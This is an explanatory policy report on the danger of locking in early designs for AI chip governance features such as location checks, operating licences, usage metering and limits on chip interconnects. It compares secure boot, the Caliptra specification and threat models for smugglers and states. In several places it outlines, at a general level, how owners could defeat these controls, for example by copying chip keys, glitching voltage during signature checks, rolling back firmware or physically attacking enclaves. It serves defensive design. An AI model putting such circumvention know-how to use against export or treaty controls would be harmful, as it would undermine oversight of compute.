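# The Risk of Locking In Premature Designs for AI Chip Governance

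## What chip governance features are, and what it means to fix a design too early

A chip governance feature is a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports, verifies or restricts where the chip runs and what its owner does with it. Researchers and lawmakers, mostly in the United States, have proposed such features to enforce export controls, check that AI developers follow domestic rules, and verify compliance with treaties that do not yet exist. A few proposals are close to being products, while others exist only on paper. Someone has to decide when each design is good enough to build into chips, write into a technical standard or require by law. Deciding too early risks lock-in, where a design persists because no single party will take on the burden of replacing it, even though engineers know of a better one.

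### Why governments look to chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor used to train AI models and to run them once they are trained (inference). According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, AI chips differ from the graphics chips in gaming computers in their massive parallel processing, high memory bandwidth and circuits specialised for AI. Most AI chips are in data centres.

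*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect it, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Governments can deny it to particular buyers. It can also be measured, by counting the arithmetic operations a training run uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that anyone can copy data and algorithms around the world, whereas chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a few companies dominate: Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 was a high-end AI chip, so a rule aimed at those chips need not affect many others. Inspecting the models themselves cannot yet replace regulating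 computing power because, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), present techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to an outside party.

The more immediate motive is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip after it leaves the exporter. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro put non-working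 replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. A secret key inside a working chip is much harder to fake than a sticker. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked industry for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it might exempt such chips from some controls.

### Five kinds of feature

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is at the location stated by its owner or in its export licence. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its own key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or within about 1,000 if the signal travelled through optical fibre.

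Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or settings, which an outside party can check. The chip signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's controllers, and the manufacturer can usually replace it with a signed update.

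An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip must have and renew to keep working. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, each licence names one chip, includes a number that stops the owner from using the licence twice, and covers a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops. Intel already sells access to some chip functions in a similar way.

Usage metering counts what a chip does, measured in clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data moved to memory or energy. A developer could use the signed count to prove that a training run stayed under a legal threshold, and the same count could be deducted from a licence's usage allowance. Nvidia's H100 chip has such counters, but Ansari rates them weak against a determined owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

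Limits on linking chips target the training of the largest models, which requires many thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed. A manufacturer could seal a fixed group of chips into a pod with only slow connections to the outside, or cap each chip's connections at a level that a regulator could later raise or lower. Either way, the chips would remain useful for smaller jobs.

Nearly all of these features depend on storing private keys on the chip where its owner can't read them. If an owner can copy a key to a second chip in another country, that chip will be able to answer the location server as if it were the first. The keys are stored in the root of trust, a usually unchangeable part of the chip that checks all other code. Existing chips have a root of trust, but CNAS notes that the H100's protections do not hold against someone with physical access to the hardware, which every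 owner has.

Some chip governance features are much closer to ready than others. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location verification would cost under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Ansari judges that on-chip metering that could withstand an adversary still needs research, and it has no working prototype.

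### Silicon, standards and law

A design can become fixed in three places, and each resists change for its own reasons.

Engineers cannot redraw a chip's circuits after it is made, so a flaw in the silicon remains until the owner retires the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes embedding thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat every one. Ten thousand blocks, at no more than 40,000 transistors each, would take up at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, but no update could rewire them. Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, which is less secure but faster to deploy and easier to correct. A designer who moves the switch into silicon therefore gains security but loses the ability to change it. Leaving a feature out can have equally lasting effects. According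 to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), nobody can add location checks or licences to chips already in use unless suitable firmware is already in place, so the gap lasts for the useful life of the installed base, meaning all the chips in use at a given time.

A committee can issue a new edition of a technical standard whenever its members agree, but revision is difficult once chip designers, server makers, and testing laboratories have built to the old edition and customers have cited it in contracts. Suspicion makes revision harder still when rival states have to rely on the same standard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and recommends a detailed international review that justifies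 each design choice. A substantial revision would presumably have to go through such a review again. The paper also raises the possibility that by the time states want a treaty, designs meant for lower-stakes commercial purposes may already be in use for governance.

A legislature can repeal a law, but repeal takes time and votes, and by then companies have paid to comply and officials have built procedures around the rule. Ansari gives an example from a related area, the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The computation used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months, and the Act allows officials to update the threshold but contains no formula for doing so. The closest case for chip features is the Chip Security Act, a US bill on checking the location of exported AI chips. It may become part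 of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

These commitments can also build on one another. CNAS recommends standards that regulators can cite in their rules, and export licences whose terms depend on a chip's features. Both are sensible ways to get companies to act. But a company that had gained access to a market by building a particular circuit to a particular standard would then have a reason to defend the circuit, the standard and the rule together.

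### The argument for caution

1. Nobody yet knows the governing regime, the threat model or the workload mix.
2. A design made now embodies guesses about all of them.
3. Early choices attract investment and legal force.
4. Wrong guesses therefore outlast the knowledge that they are wrong.

The governing regime is the set of rules a feature serves and the authority behind them. It may be an export control, a domestic law, an international treaty or an industry agreement. A threat model is a description of who the designers expect to attack the feature and what access, skill and money those attackers would have. The workload mix is the proportion of training, inference and other jobs that chips run, and how operators distribute those jobs across chips.

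Ansari's comparison of 20 mechanisms against four settings, from industry self-regulation to a multilateral treaty, shows how much the regime matters. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Any design that engineers could lock in today would therefore suit some other regime better than a treaty, and a state-level adversary might well defeat it.

The limit on linking chips is designed around a guess that training a leading model requires fast connections among many chips. O'Gara and colleagues observe that developers are getting better at training over slower links between separate sites, which would badly weaken such a limit but affect location checks and licences less. They warn designers not to "overfit" to the most common chips of the day. CNAS similarly wants adjustable limits, so that policy can keep up "without locking in a particular approach for an entire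 generation of hardware".

The argument depends mostly on the claim about investment and legal force. If that claim were false, a wrong guess would waste only one product cycle.

### The reply

5. Owners replace chips quickly, so each new generation is a chance to correct the last.
6. Manufacturers can update much of a feature after they have sold the chip.
7. Only use shows what is wrong with a design, so waiting does not supply the missing knowledge.

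A chip generation is a family of chips that share one architecture, and the next family replaces it after a year or more. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator lasts about three years, or is upgraded every two. They see a security benefit in this turnover, because attackers have to start again if each generation fixes the vulnerabilities of the previous one.

The most ambitious plan for updating is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, programmable processor that can check or enforce whatever rules the parties agree on. This processor could block the chip unless its owner installed a firmware update at set intervals, such as every three months. The guesses about regime and workload would then be mostly in software, but the enclosure and the processor would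 still be hardware. Petrie and colleagues also concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

One argument against waiting is that only use reveals a design's faults. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, calls it a "Catch-22" when trade associations ask for validation at global scale before any deployment, since nobody can produce that evidence without deploying. During a delay, manufacturers also keep shipping chips without the features, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that these chips are harder to govern later.

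Both sides can agree that the regime, the adversary and the workloads are unknown. They disagree about how long a mistake would last, which may differ between chips, standards and laws. Replacing every chip within a few years removes a bad circuit, but if the standard and the law still require it, the next generation of chips will include it too.

### Who holds which view

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, warned against premature commitment in 2024. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would bear the costs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster told reporters that Nvidia, one of those members, had privately said it could meet them. Newsroom America reports both statements. If Foster is right, the claim that the mandates may be infeasible is much weaker, though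 they are still untested. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the act could introduce new security weaknesses.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives the fullest case for acting early and correcting later, and it proposes a staged rollout. Petrie and colleagues want development to begin as soon as possible, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants location verification deployed now. The camps overlap. O'Gara and colleagues caution against both overfitting and delay in the same work, and CNAS wants the government to pursue country-level location checks immediately but warns that rushing other features could force bad trade-offs between security and usability. We therefore have to judge separately whether each feature is premature, and each step in that judgment bears on particular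 claims among the seven.

| Step in judging a design | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Sort its parts by how easily they can change | Manufacturers can update much of a feature (6) |
| List what is still unknown | The regime, threat model and workload mix are unknown, and the design embodies guesses about them (1, 2) |
| Judge whether a poor first choice would persist | Early choices attract investment and legal force (3) |
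| Compare it with earlier security hardware | Wrong guesses outlast the knowledge that they are wrong (4) |
| Estimate how fast new chip generations correct a mistake | Owners replace chips quickly enough to matter (5) |
| Choose between committing, waiting and building in flexibility | Only use shows what is wrong (7) |
| Write the standard or law so that it can be revised | Legal force makes an early choice hard to undo (3) |

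## Sort the parts of a design by how easily they can be changed later

The case for acting early relies on manufacturers being able to update much of a feature after they sell the chip, but they can update only some parts of it. An operating licence, for example, needs a circuit that counts the chip's clock cycles, firmware that compares the count with the licence, a server that issues licences, and a regulation on who may have one. Officials can amend the regulation without touching the chip, but nobody can add the counter to a chip that was made without one.

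### Seven layers, from least to most changeable

The hardest layer to change is the read-only code that runs when a chip powers on, together with the keys and identity numbers that the manufacturer sets in the factory. The code is part of the chip's circuit pattern. Keys are often stored in fuses, tiny links that a pulse of voltage permanently alters. The chip designer decides what goes into this layer, and the decision lasts for the life of the chip. Firmware can sometimes work around a faulty circuit elsewhere by not using it, but it can't work around code that runs before any firmware does.

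The designer can change the other circuits on the die (the piece of silicon that makes up the chip) only in a later chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding such a change to all leading accelerators would take one to four years. They call this estimate rough because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules.

A technician can also replace some parts on a server's circuit boards, such as the network controller, which connects the AI chips to the wider data centre, and the management module, which monitors the server. Amazon already fits its own network controllers in some racks of Nvidia chips. Replacing a part requires a supplier, the data centre's consent and a visit to every server. If nobody replaces it, it stays in use as long as the server does. However, because these parts are replaceable, an owner can also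 remove one that was installed for a regulator.

Firmware takes months to change. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that a manufacturer could build a trial version of a firmware operating licence in three months and a sturdier one in six. The manufacturer then has to sign the new firmware, and the owner has to install it. Otherwise the old firmware stays in place indefinitely, so Petrie suggests that governments compel the update or that manufacturers make it a condition of the warranty.

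Software on the server's ordinary processors is even easier to change, because whoever runs the server can replace it without anyone's signature. A regulator can therefore get a new version into use quickly if the owner cooperates, but an uncooperative owner can delete it just as quickly.

The outside servers that check a chip's location or issue its licences belong to a regulator, a manufacturer or a contractor, who can change them without the chip owner's help as long as the chips can still read the servers' messages. The message format may therefore outlast both the servers and the chips. Petrie's 2024 design uses the same licence format for a firmware version and a later hardware version, so that one approval process can serve both.

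The written rule is technically the easiest part of a design to change because it needs no engineering, but changing it can be politically difficult. A president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas amending a treaty requires other governments to agree. Executive Order 14110, which required US developers to report very large training runs, was issued in October 2023, and Ansari notes that another order revoked it in January 2025. A chip built to enforce a rule that lasts 15 months will still contain the circuits for it long after the rule is gone.

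### How a chip decides which firmware to run

Updates are useful only if the chip can tell a real one from a forgery. The check is called secure boot, and Caliptra is a convenient example because its design is public. Caliptra is a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded for data-centre chips. In the version 2.0 specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, the check works roughly as follows:

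1. The chip powers on and runs its read-only code.
2. This code receives a package containing the firmware, the manufacturer's public keys and the manufacturer's signatures.
3. It computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the key list in the package and compares it with a hash in the chip's fuses. A forger's keys would produce a different hash, and the chip would refuse to start.
4. It looks in the fuses to see whether the manufacturer has revoked the key in use.
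5. It uses the key to verify the signature on the package's header. The header leads to a hash of each piece of firmware, so changing even one bit of the firmware causes a mismatch.
6. It compares the firmware's security version number with a counter in the fuses, and rejects any firmware with a lower number.

The last step is rollback protection. Without it, an owner could reinstall an old release that has a known flaw or predates the licence check, and the chip would accept it because it carries a genuine manufacturer's signature. The counter can only go up, because nobody can restore a fuse, and it can run out. The Caliptra specification requires room for at least 64 increases, which manufacturers are expected to use sparingly.

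Rollback protection does not force anyone to update. Petrie points out that if a chip's owner never installs the repaired firmware, the chip can keep running the flawed release indefinitely, because its counter has not moved. Petrie proposes having the chip attest to its counter value, so that a regulator can see which owners have updated.

### Whose signature the chip accepts

Secure boot allows firmware to be replaced but also limits who can replace it, because the hash in the fuses ties the chip to one manufacturer's keys for life. A manufacturer using Caliptra can list four keys of the standard type and revoke any that are stolen. It can therefore move to a new key three times, but only to keys it chose before the chip left the factory.

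Caliptra can also require a signature from the chip's owner. Cloud companies want this because it stops a manufacturer from installing firmware they have not approved. In a governance feature, though, the same requirement would let owners veto any update that tightened a restriction on them.

Petrie's firmware licence has two levels of authority. The regulator signs licences, which the chip checks against a public key in its firmware, and the manufacturer signs the firmware. The design is easy to adapt if a new regulator takes over, because the manufacturer can issue an update with the new regulator's key. But the manufacturer could also remove the regulator's key, and so could anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key or bribed an employee to misuse it.

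*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key for signing licences is the real governing authority, so designers should not treat custody of the key as a technical detail. The firmware key matters even more in Petrie's design, because its holder can decide whose licences are valid. A rival government would have little reason to trust a treaty if one American company could use that key to change how the treaty was enforced.

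### Four ways to add a feature

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (the sealed enclosure and checking processor introduced earlier). The slower ways are generally more secure.

Building the hardware into the main chip or its board gives the best protection. Attackers would struggle to alter signals that never leave the chip. The checking processor would be part of the same piece of silicon as the main chip, so smugglers could not divert chips before someone added it. The design work would take one to four years, and it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in all before such chips displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. This approach also needs extensive help from each chip designer and would not cover existing chips.

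Retrofitting is faster. A third party could make a card for a spare server slot, or a replacement network controller, and install it in servers whose chips are already in use. This might even work for chips in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products. But a separate part is easier to disconnect, so the server may also need a retrofitted enclosure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that only some functions could be retrofitted, and that older chips would run for years with limited guarantees or none.

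A firmware update is even quicker, and code running on the AI chip has good access to what the chip is doing. But the update can be only as secure as the existing hardware. An attacker with physical access to the chip can disturb its voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, and an unprotected chip may then accept an invalid signature. Existing hardware can also limit how the feature is used. Petrie's licensing design records each used licence in spare fuses, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds left. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days each, even if a regulator might prefer weekly ones.

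Software is the fastest option. It would rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can produce signed evidence of which programs it loaded. A developer could use that evidence to prove how it trained one model but could still train another without the software. Petrie and Aarne think this might be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to cheat.

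The layers that a regulator can most easily correct are therefore also the easiest for an owner to attack. One response is to use the layers in sequence. Petrie would start with firmware and move to hardware two to four years later. Ansari similarly suggests starting usage metering with the counters in today's chips where cloud providers cooperate, and using a sealed processor where regulators need more assurance. A weak first version is easier to justify if everyone understands that it is temporary and nobody relies on it against a government.

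### What an updatable processor still fixes

Petrie and Aarne call the checking processor a guarantee processor. It signs a certificate if the AI chip has complied with the current rules, and the developer can show the certificate to an outsider without revealing the model.

One possible rule limits the number of operations used to produce a model. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, the true total is 3,000. But if each chip kept one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's method, each guarantee processor instead keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed and attaches this list to any data it sends. A list covering a million chips would be only about 30 megabytes. Engineers could add this rule to processors already sold for another purpose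 by updating them.

But they could do so only if the processor was placed where it could read and label all the data passing between chips. Petrie and Aarne list five signals that a guarantee processor might use: the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power consumption. The processor's position determines which of these it can observe, and an update can't change that position.

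For outside developers, Petrie and Aarne favour the network controller. On an H100 server, it would handle traffic to the wider network, at about 128 gigabytes a second, but not the direct links between neighbouring chips, which carry up to 900. Reading the AI chip's memory might fill this gap, but a skilled attacker might feed the controller false readings. The management module would be simpler to replace, but it is off the main data path and its readings would be easier to fake. If a designer chose it because the current rule needs only power readings, a later rule on data flows would be much harder to enforce.

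A guarantee processor's speed is also fixed. To repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all the data on an H100's fast links would take roughly 3 per cent of the chip's capacity, and encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11 per cent. If data speeds rise, a processor that all the data must pass through may need replacing sooner than one that only takes measurements.

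The remaining fixed choice, who can approve updates, is political. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The threshold could vary by update, with a large majority needed to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a number within an agreed range. Any *k* parties can then impose an update, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one, so with seven parties and a threshold of five, three can block. An update can change the list of parties or the threshold, but only if it passes under the existing rule, so in this example three founding members can keep the original arrangement for as long as the chips last.

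Owners may also ask for permanent promises, but each one moves part of the design back into the least changeable layer. For example, Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback version of the rules that would slow the chip down but that no later update could remove. Owners would then know the worst that anyone could do to them, but if a researcher found a security flaw in the fallback, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

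### A worked example: signatures and quantum computers

Most secure boot systems check firmware with a signature scheme such as ECDSA, which a powerful quantum computer might break. An attacker could then forge the manufacturer's signature and load any firmware, including firmware without the governance features. Quantum-resistant schemes exist, but read-only boot code that supports only ECDSA cannot be updated to use them. Designers therefore have to include a quantum-resistant scheme before they know when it will be needed or which one the industry will adopt.

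Caliptra's designers dealt with this in stages. Version 1.0, from March 2024, could check ECDSA signatures alone or together with signatures from LMS, a quantum-resistant scheme that the US government wanted in use by 2025. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification for that version's read-only code, one fuse turns on the LMS check. The hash in the fuses must then cover 32 LMS keys as well as the four ECDSA keys, so a manufacturer that wanted the option had to create the LMS keys before selling the chip. At Caliptra's settings, each LMS key can sign only 32,768 (2<sup>15</sup>) times.

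Version 2.0 followed in July 2025 and added another quantum-resistant scheme, ML-DSA, to meet newer federal requirements. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* 2.1 specification, the current line's code always requires two signatures, one from ECDSA and one from either LMS or ML-DSA, so a forger would have to break both schemes. Fuses determine which quantum-resistant scheme the chip uses.

A version 1.0 chip cannot make the same change. Its read-only code contains no ML-DSA check, and its firmware package has only 1,620 bytes for a quantum-resistant signature, while an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627. The designers had correctly predicted the need for quantum resistance, but just 16 months later they added a scheme that the first version couldn't use. The mistake, if it was one, did little harm because LMS remains an accepted option. A chip that could check only ECDSA would have been in a much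 worse position.

Even Caliptra, an open project, needs new silicon for each improvement. For example, Microsoft says the ML-DSA circuits in version 2.1 are protected against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as power consumption. Major technical decisions also require a three-quarters vote of the four founding companies, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation on the project. Governments have no vote, so a regulator that required Caliptra would depend on those companies for later versions.

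Adding the new check in a layer that is easier to change helps only partly. Espressif, which makes small processors for connected devices, built a prototype that checks an ML-DSA signature at a later stage of start-up and leaves the older check in read-only code unchanged (Espressif, 2026). An attacker who could forge the older signature could presumably replace the later-stage code, including the ML-DSA check.

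The embedded off-switch would be harder to change than Caliptra. Petrie's 2025 design puts the licensing authority's public keys in the circuit pattern of each security block, because keys written after manufacture could be wrong by accident or sabotage. Most blocks would use ECDSA. Caliptra's fuses let a manufacturer revoke a stolen key, but a key in the circuit pattern stays valid for as long as the chip works. Petrie would limit the damage by giving each batch of chips different keys and requiring several parties to cooperate in using them. A new regulator would still need the old private keys, and it could never be certain that its predecessor had kept no copy. If every copy were lost, the chips would stop working permanently.

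Petrie would protect against a broken signature scheme by varying the blocks. Some would use quantum-resistant schemes, others would share a secret key with the authority, and a few would use no cryptography at all. An attacker who broke ECDSA would still have to defeat the others. But these blocks have built-in limits too. A block without cryptography, for example, would hold 10,000 secret bits and accept a licence that correctly stated 50 of them. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper could know half the secret and would need only about a year to guess a valid licence. The designer therefore has to estimate the chip's working life in advance, and the block becomes less secure if the owner keeps the chip longer.

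The off-switch therefore protects well against physical attack, but it is a poor choice if control of the regime may pass to someone else. Caliptra is easier to adapt, but its threat model excludes attackers who open up the chip, so a regulator could not rely on it alone against a determined state.

### Three features compared

Sorting a feature by layer shows where its riskiest guesses are. In ping-based location verification, most of these are in firmware and outside servers, where an operator can correct a bad distance estimate for every chip at once. That would change if new chips worked only when they could securely attest to their location, as *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes. An error in the location check could then disable a lawful owner's chips, and part of the check would have to move into hardware to resist tampering.

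A firmware operating licence can also mostly be changed later, except for who signs the firmware. A fixed limit on links between chips has its main guess, the permitted speed or group size, built into the hardware, but it doesn't have to be. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections, and in Petrie and Aarne's version, a chip can exchange data only with chips that an outside server has approved. The regulator could then change the limit on the server, although the chips would still need encryption circuits that are fast enough.

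| Layer | Ping-based location verification | Operating licence in firmware | Fixed limit on links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only code and factory keys | The chip's private key; the manufacturer's firmware keys | The chip's identity number; the manufacturer's firmware keys; spare fuses for used licences | Identities of the permitted chips, if the design lists them |
| Logic on the die | Circuits that sign the reply | The clock-cycle counter | The maximum connection speed |
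| Components on the board | The network connection, which affects timing | Nothing specific | The wiring that joins a fixed group of chips |
| Firmware | The code that answers the server | The licence check; the regulator's public key | Nothing that can raise the limit |
| Software | The program that passes messages on | The program that requests and loads licences | Nothing that can raise the limit |
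| Outside servers | The timing and the distance estimate | Approval and signing of licences | Nothing |
| Written rule | Where a chip may be and how often to check | Who may have a licence, and for how much use | Which chips need the limit |
| Hardest error to correct | A stolen or copied chip key | The wrong party in control of firmware | A limit at the wrong level |

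## List what is still unknown: the regime, the adversary and the workloads

In 2024 Lennart Heim proposed that designers of chip governance features first describe the threat model, then work out how much assurance the governing authority needs against that threat, and only then pick a mechanism. He warned against "premature confident advocacy and implementation", which becomes more likely when people start with the mechanism.

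Suppose a broker plans to buy 2,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia and send them on to China. The broker will have physical access to the chips and some money, but probably no chip engineers. The export authority needs to know within a month that the chips have moved. Several mechanisms could detect this, including one that requires no change to the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to confirm that none leaves. Governments could start this immediately if the host country let the inspectors in. A location check on the chip reduces the need for visits, but it fails if the broker can copy the chip's private key.

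A designer who started with a mechanism might instead choose the attestation that H100 chips already offer, which can show what firmware a chip is running. But the broker has no need to change the firmware, so every chip could pass the check from a data centre in China, and the feature would do nothing about smuggling even though it worked. Officials who had paid for it might even start to describe their problem as firmware tampering, because that is what they can detect.

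Heim's order is hard to follow because nobody can fully describe the threat yet. The threat depends on which regime the feature will serve, how far chip owners will go to defeat it, and which workloads the regime needs to control.

### The governing regime

An export control, a domestic law and a treaty could all require chips with operating licences, but each would need a different version.

The versions would differ in who holds the keys. Under an export control, one government decides, so CNAS can propose that either the manufacturer or a regulator issue the licences. The same arrangement could work under a domestic law, since a developer who objects can go to court. A treaty is harder because few governments would let a rival switch off their chips. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, often a model for AI treaties, works with its members' consent and cannot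 shut down a reactor remotely. Sharing the keys among several governments might help, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

Rival governments may also distrust the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers fitting each device with two security processors, one from each bloc of countries, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each processor would then block a backdoor in the other. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. A company building chips to comply with an American export control would have no reason to include the second processor.

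The regimes also differ in what data the authority may see. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, an export authority needs to know whether a chip has moved to a restricted region or is involved in a prohibited use or with a prohibited user. A domestic regulator can get much of its information from cloud companies, whose billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Petrie and Aarne doubt that all the parties to a treaty would trust anyone with such detailed data, so their guarantee processor issues a certificate without revealing the model. A chip that could only send raw usage logs to a server might suit a domestic regulator but be unacceptable under a treaty.

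The final difference is physical protection. A device can be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a detectable trace, or tamper-proof, meaning that interference fails. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying a treaty, because the other parties only need to learn that someone has cheated. Enforcement requires more than tamper evidence, since a government that has openly abandoned the treaty won't care about leaving a trace.

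Tamper evidence also depends on inspections. If an owner has altered 1 per cent of its chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random and recognise every altered one, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). If the owner has altered only 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A domestic regulator can demand access to the chips, but an American export official cannot inspect a chip that smugglers have taken to China, and so will not see any evidence of tampering on it. An export control may therefore need stronger hardware than a treaty that gives inspectors access.

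Ansari compared 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The comparison also shows which mechanisms suit each of the other settings and how ready they are.

| Setting | Mechanisms that fit best | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud billing records; cloud companies' own access rules; attestation of workloads | Mostly in use, but attestation that could serve governance needs research |
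| Domestic regulation | Cloud billing records; identity checks on cloud customers; software that recognises training jobs; attestation of workloads; licences for large training runs | Mostly in use or close, with the same exception |
| Agreement between two states | Export controls; controls on chipmaking equipment; location checks; remote attestation; remote disablement | Export controls are in use and basic location checks are close; disablement needs research |
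| Treaty among many states | On-chip metering; proof of training; guarantee processors; off-switches; inspections; controls on chipmaking equipment | The first four need research |

Proof of training would require a developer to save snapshots of a model during training, so that an inspector could re-run parts of the process and compare the results. Ansari found no production-grade version. The mismatch is only partial, because inspections and some equipment controls are possible now. The ratings also rest on Ansari's reading of the literature, not on tests or a survey of engineers. But a company designing its next chip would still find little that suits a treaty, and governments that later signed one would have to accept the company's choice or start again.

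### The adversary

CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little to gain from cheating, and the feature mainly has to catch mistakes and careless staff. A covert adversary will cheat if it expects to escape detection, while an open adversary will cheat even if it expects to be caught.

Petrie and Aarne describe the resources each type of adversary might have. A company secretly breaking a domestic law would have to limit the scheme to a few trusted employees, since anyone involved might report it, although dozens took part when Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. A state secretly violating a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists. A state that had openly abandoned the treaty could assign thousands, and if they found a flaw in the firmware, the state could exploit it on every chip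 it owned.

Ansari sorts adversaries by skill and resources into commercial firms, well-funded groups outside government, and states. A useful threat model also covers how openly an adversary can attack, because openness is a poor guide to skill. A smuggler whose chips are beyond the reach of inspectors can attack them openly but may know little about hardware, while a law-abiding chip company could probably defeat the feature easily but has strong reasons not to.

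It should also state how many chips the attacker has to defeat. One may be enough to steal a valuable model, while evading a limit on training could require thousands. Ansari thinks that opening and editing thousands of chips one at a time would be uneconomic even for a state. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is more worrying, because it would reach every chip in a production run and a tougher enclosure would not help against it.

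These judgments affect how much silicon a feature needs. Ansari considers the transistor budget for each security block in Petrie's off-switch tight once designers add protection against voltage attacks and leaks through power consumption, both of which well-funded groups outside government could use. Doubling the size of all 10,000 blocks would still use only about 1 per cent of the transistors on an H100, but designers have to decide on the extra protection before manufacture.

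### Why a cloud security feature may fail against a hostile owner

Many proposals would build on the trusted execution environments, or enclaves, that server processors and some AI chips already have. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that cloud customers want enclaves because customers run private programs on someone else's machine. The enclave encrypts the customer's data in memory and provides signed evidence that lets the customer check that the cloud company has not changed the program.

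In that arrangement, the customer chose the program and wants the check to succeed, but a governance feature may face a company that owns the chips, writes the program and wants to deceive the regulator. The chip might accurately attest to loading a program that breaks the rules, so someone still has to examine the program. An enclave also can't control what happens to data after the program sends it to another machine.

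The physical threat also differs from the one in cloud computing, where a company would lose its customers if they caught it attacking its own servers with laboratory equipment. A smuggler or a hostile state has no such customers. Makers of enclaves generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as outside their threat model, and in 2025 researchers showed that the enclaves in leading server processors are vulnerable to an owner with physical access.

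Gloria Z nevertheless makes a good case for using enclaves. Companies such as Apple and Google already build private AI services on them, and a customer's device checks those enclaves much as an auditor would, so the companies have a commercial reason to fix many of the problems regulators would face. But customers may never pay for enclaves that resist a hostile owner, and Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest remaining problem. Enclaves look like a reasonable start for domestic rules, where inspections and legal penalties can make up for their weaknesses, but they are a poor choice for chips held by an openly hostile owner.

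### A bandwidth limit that lasted a year

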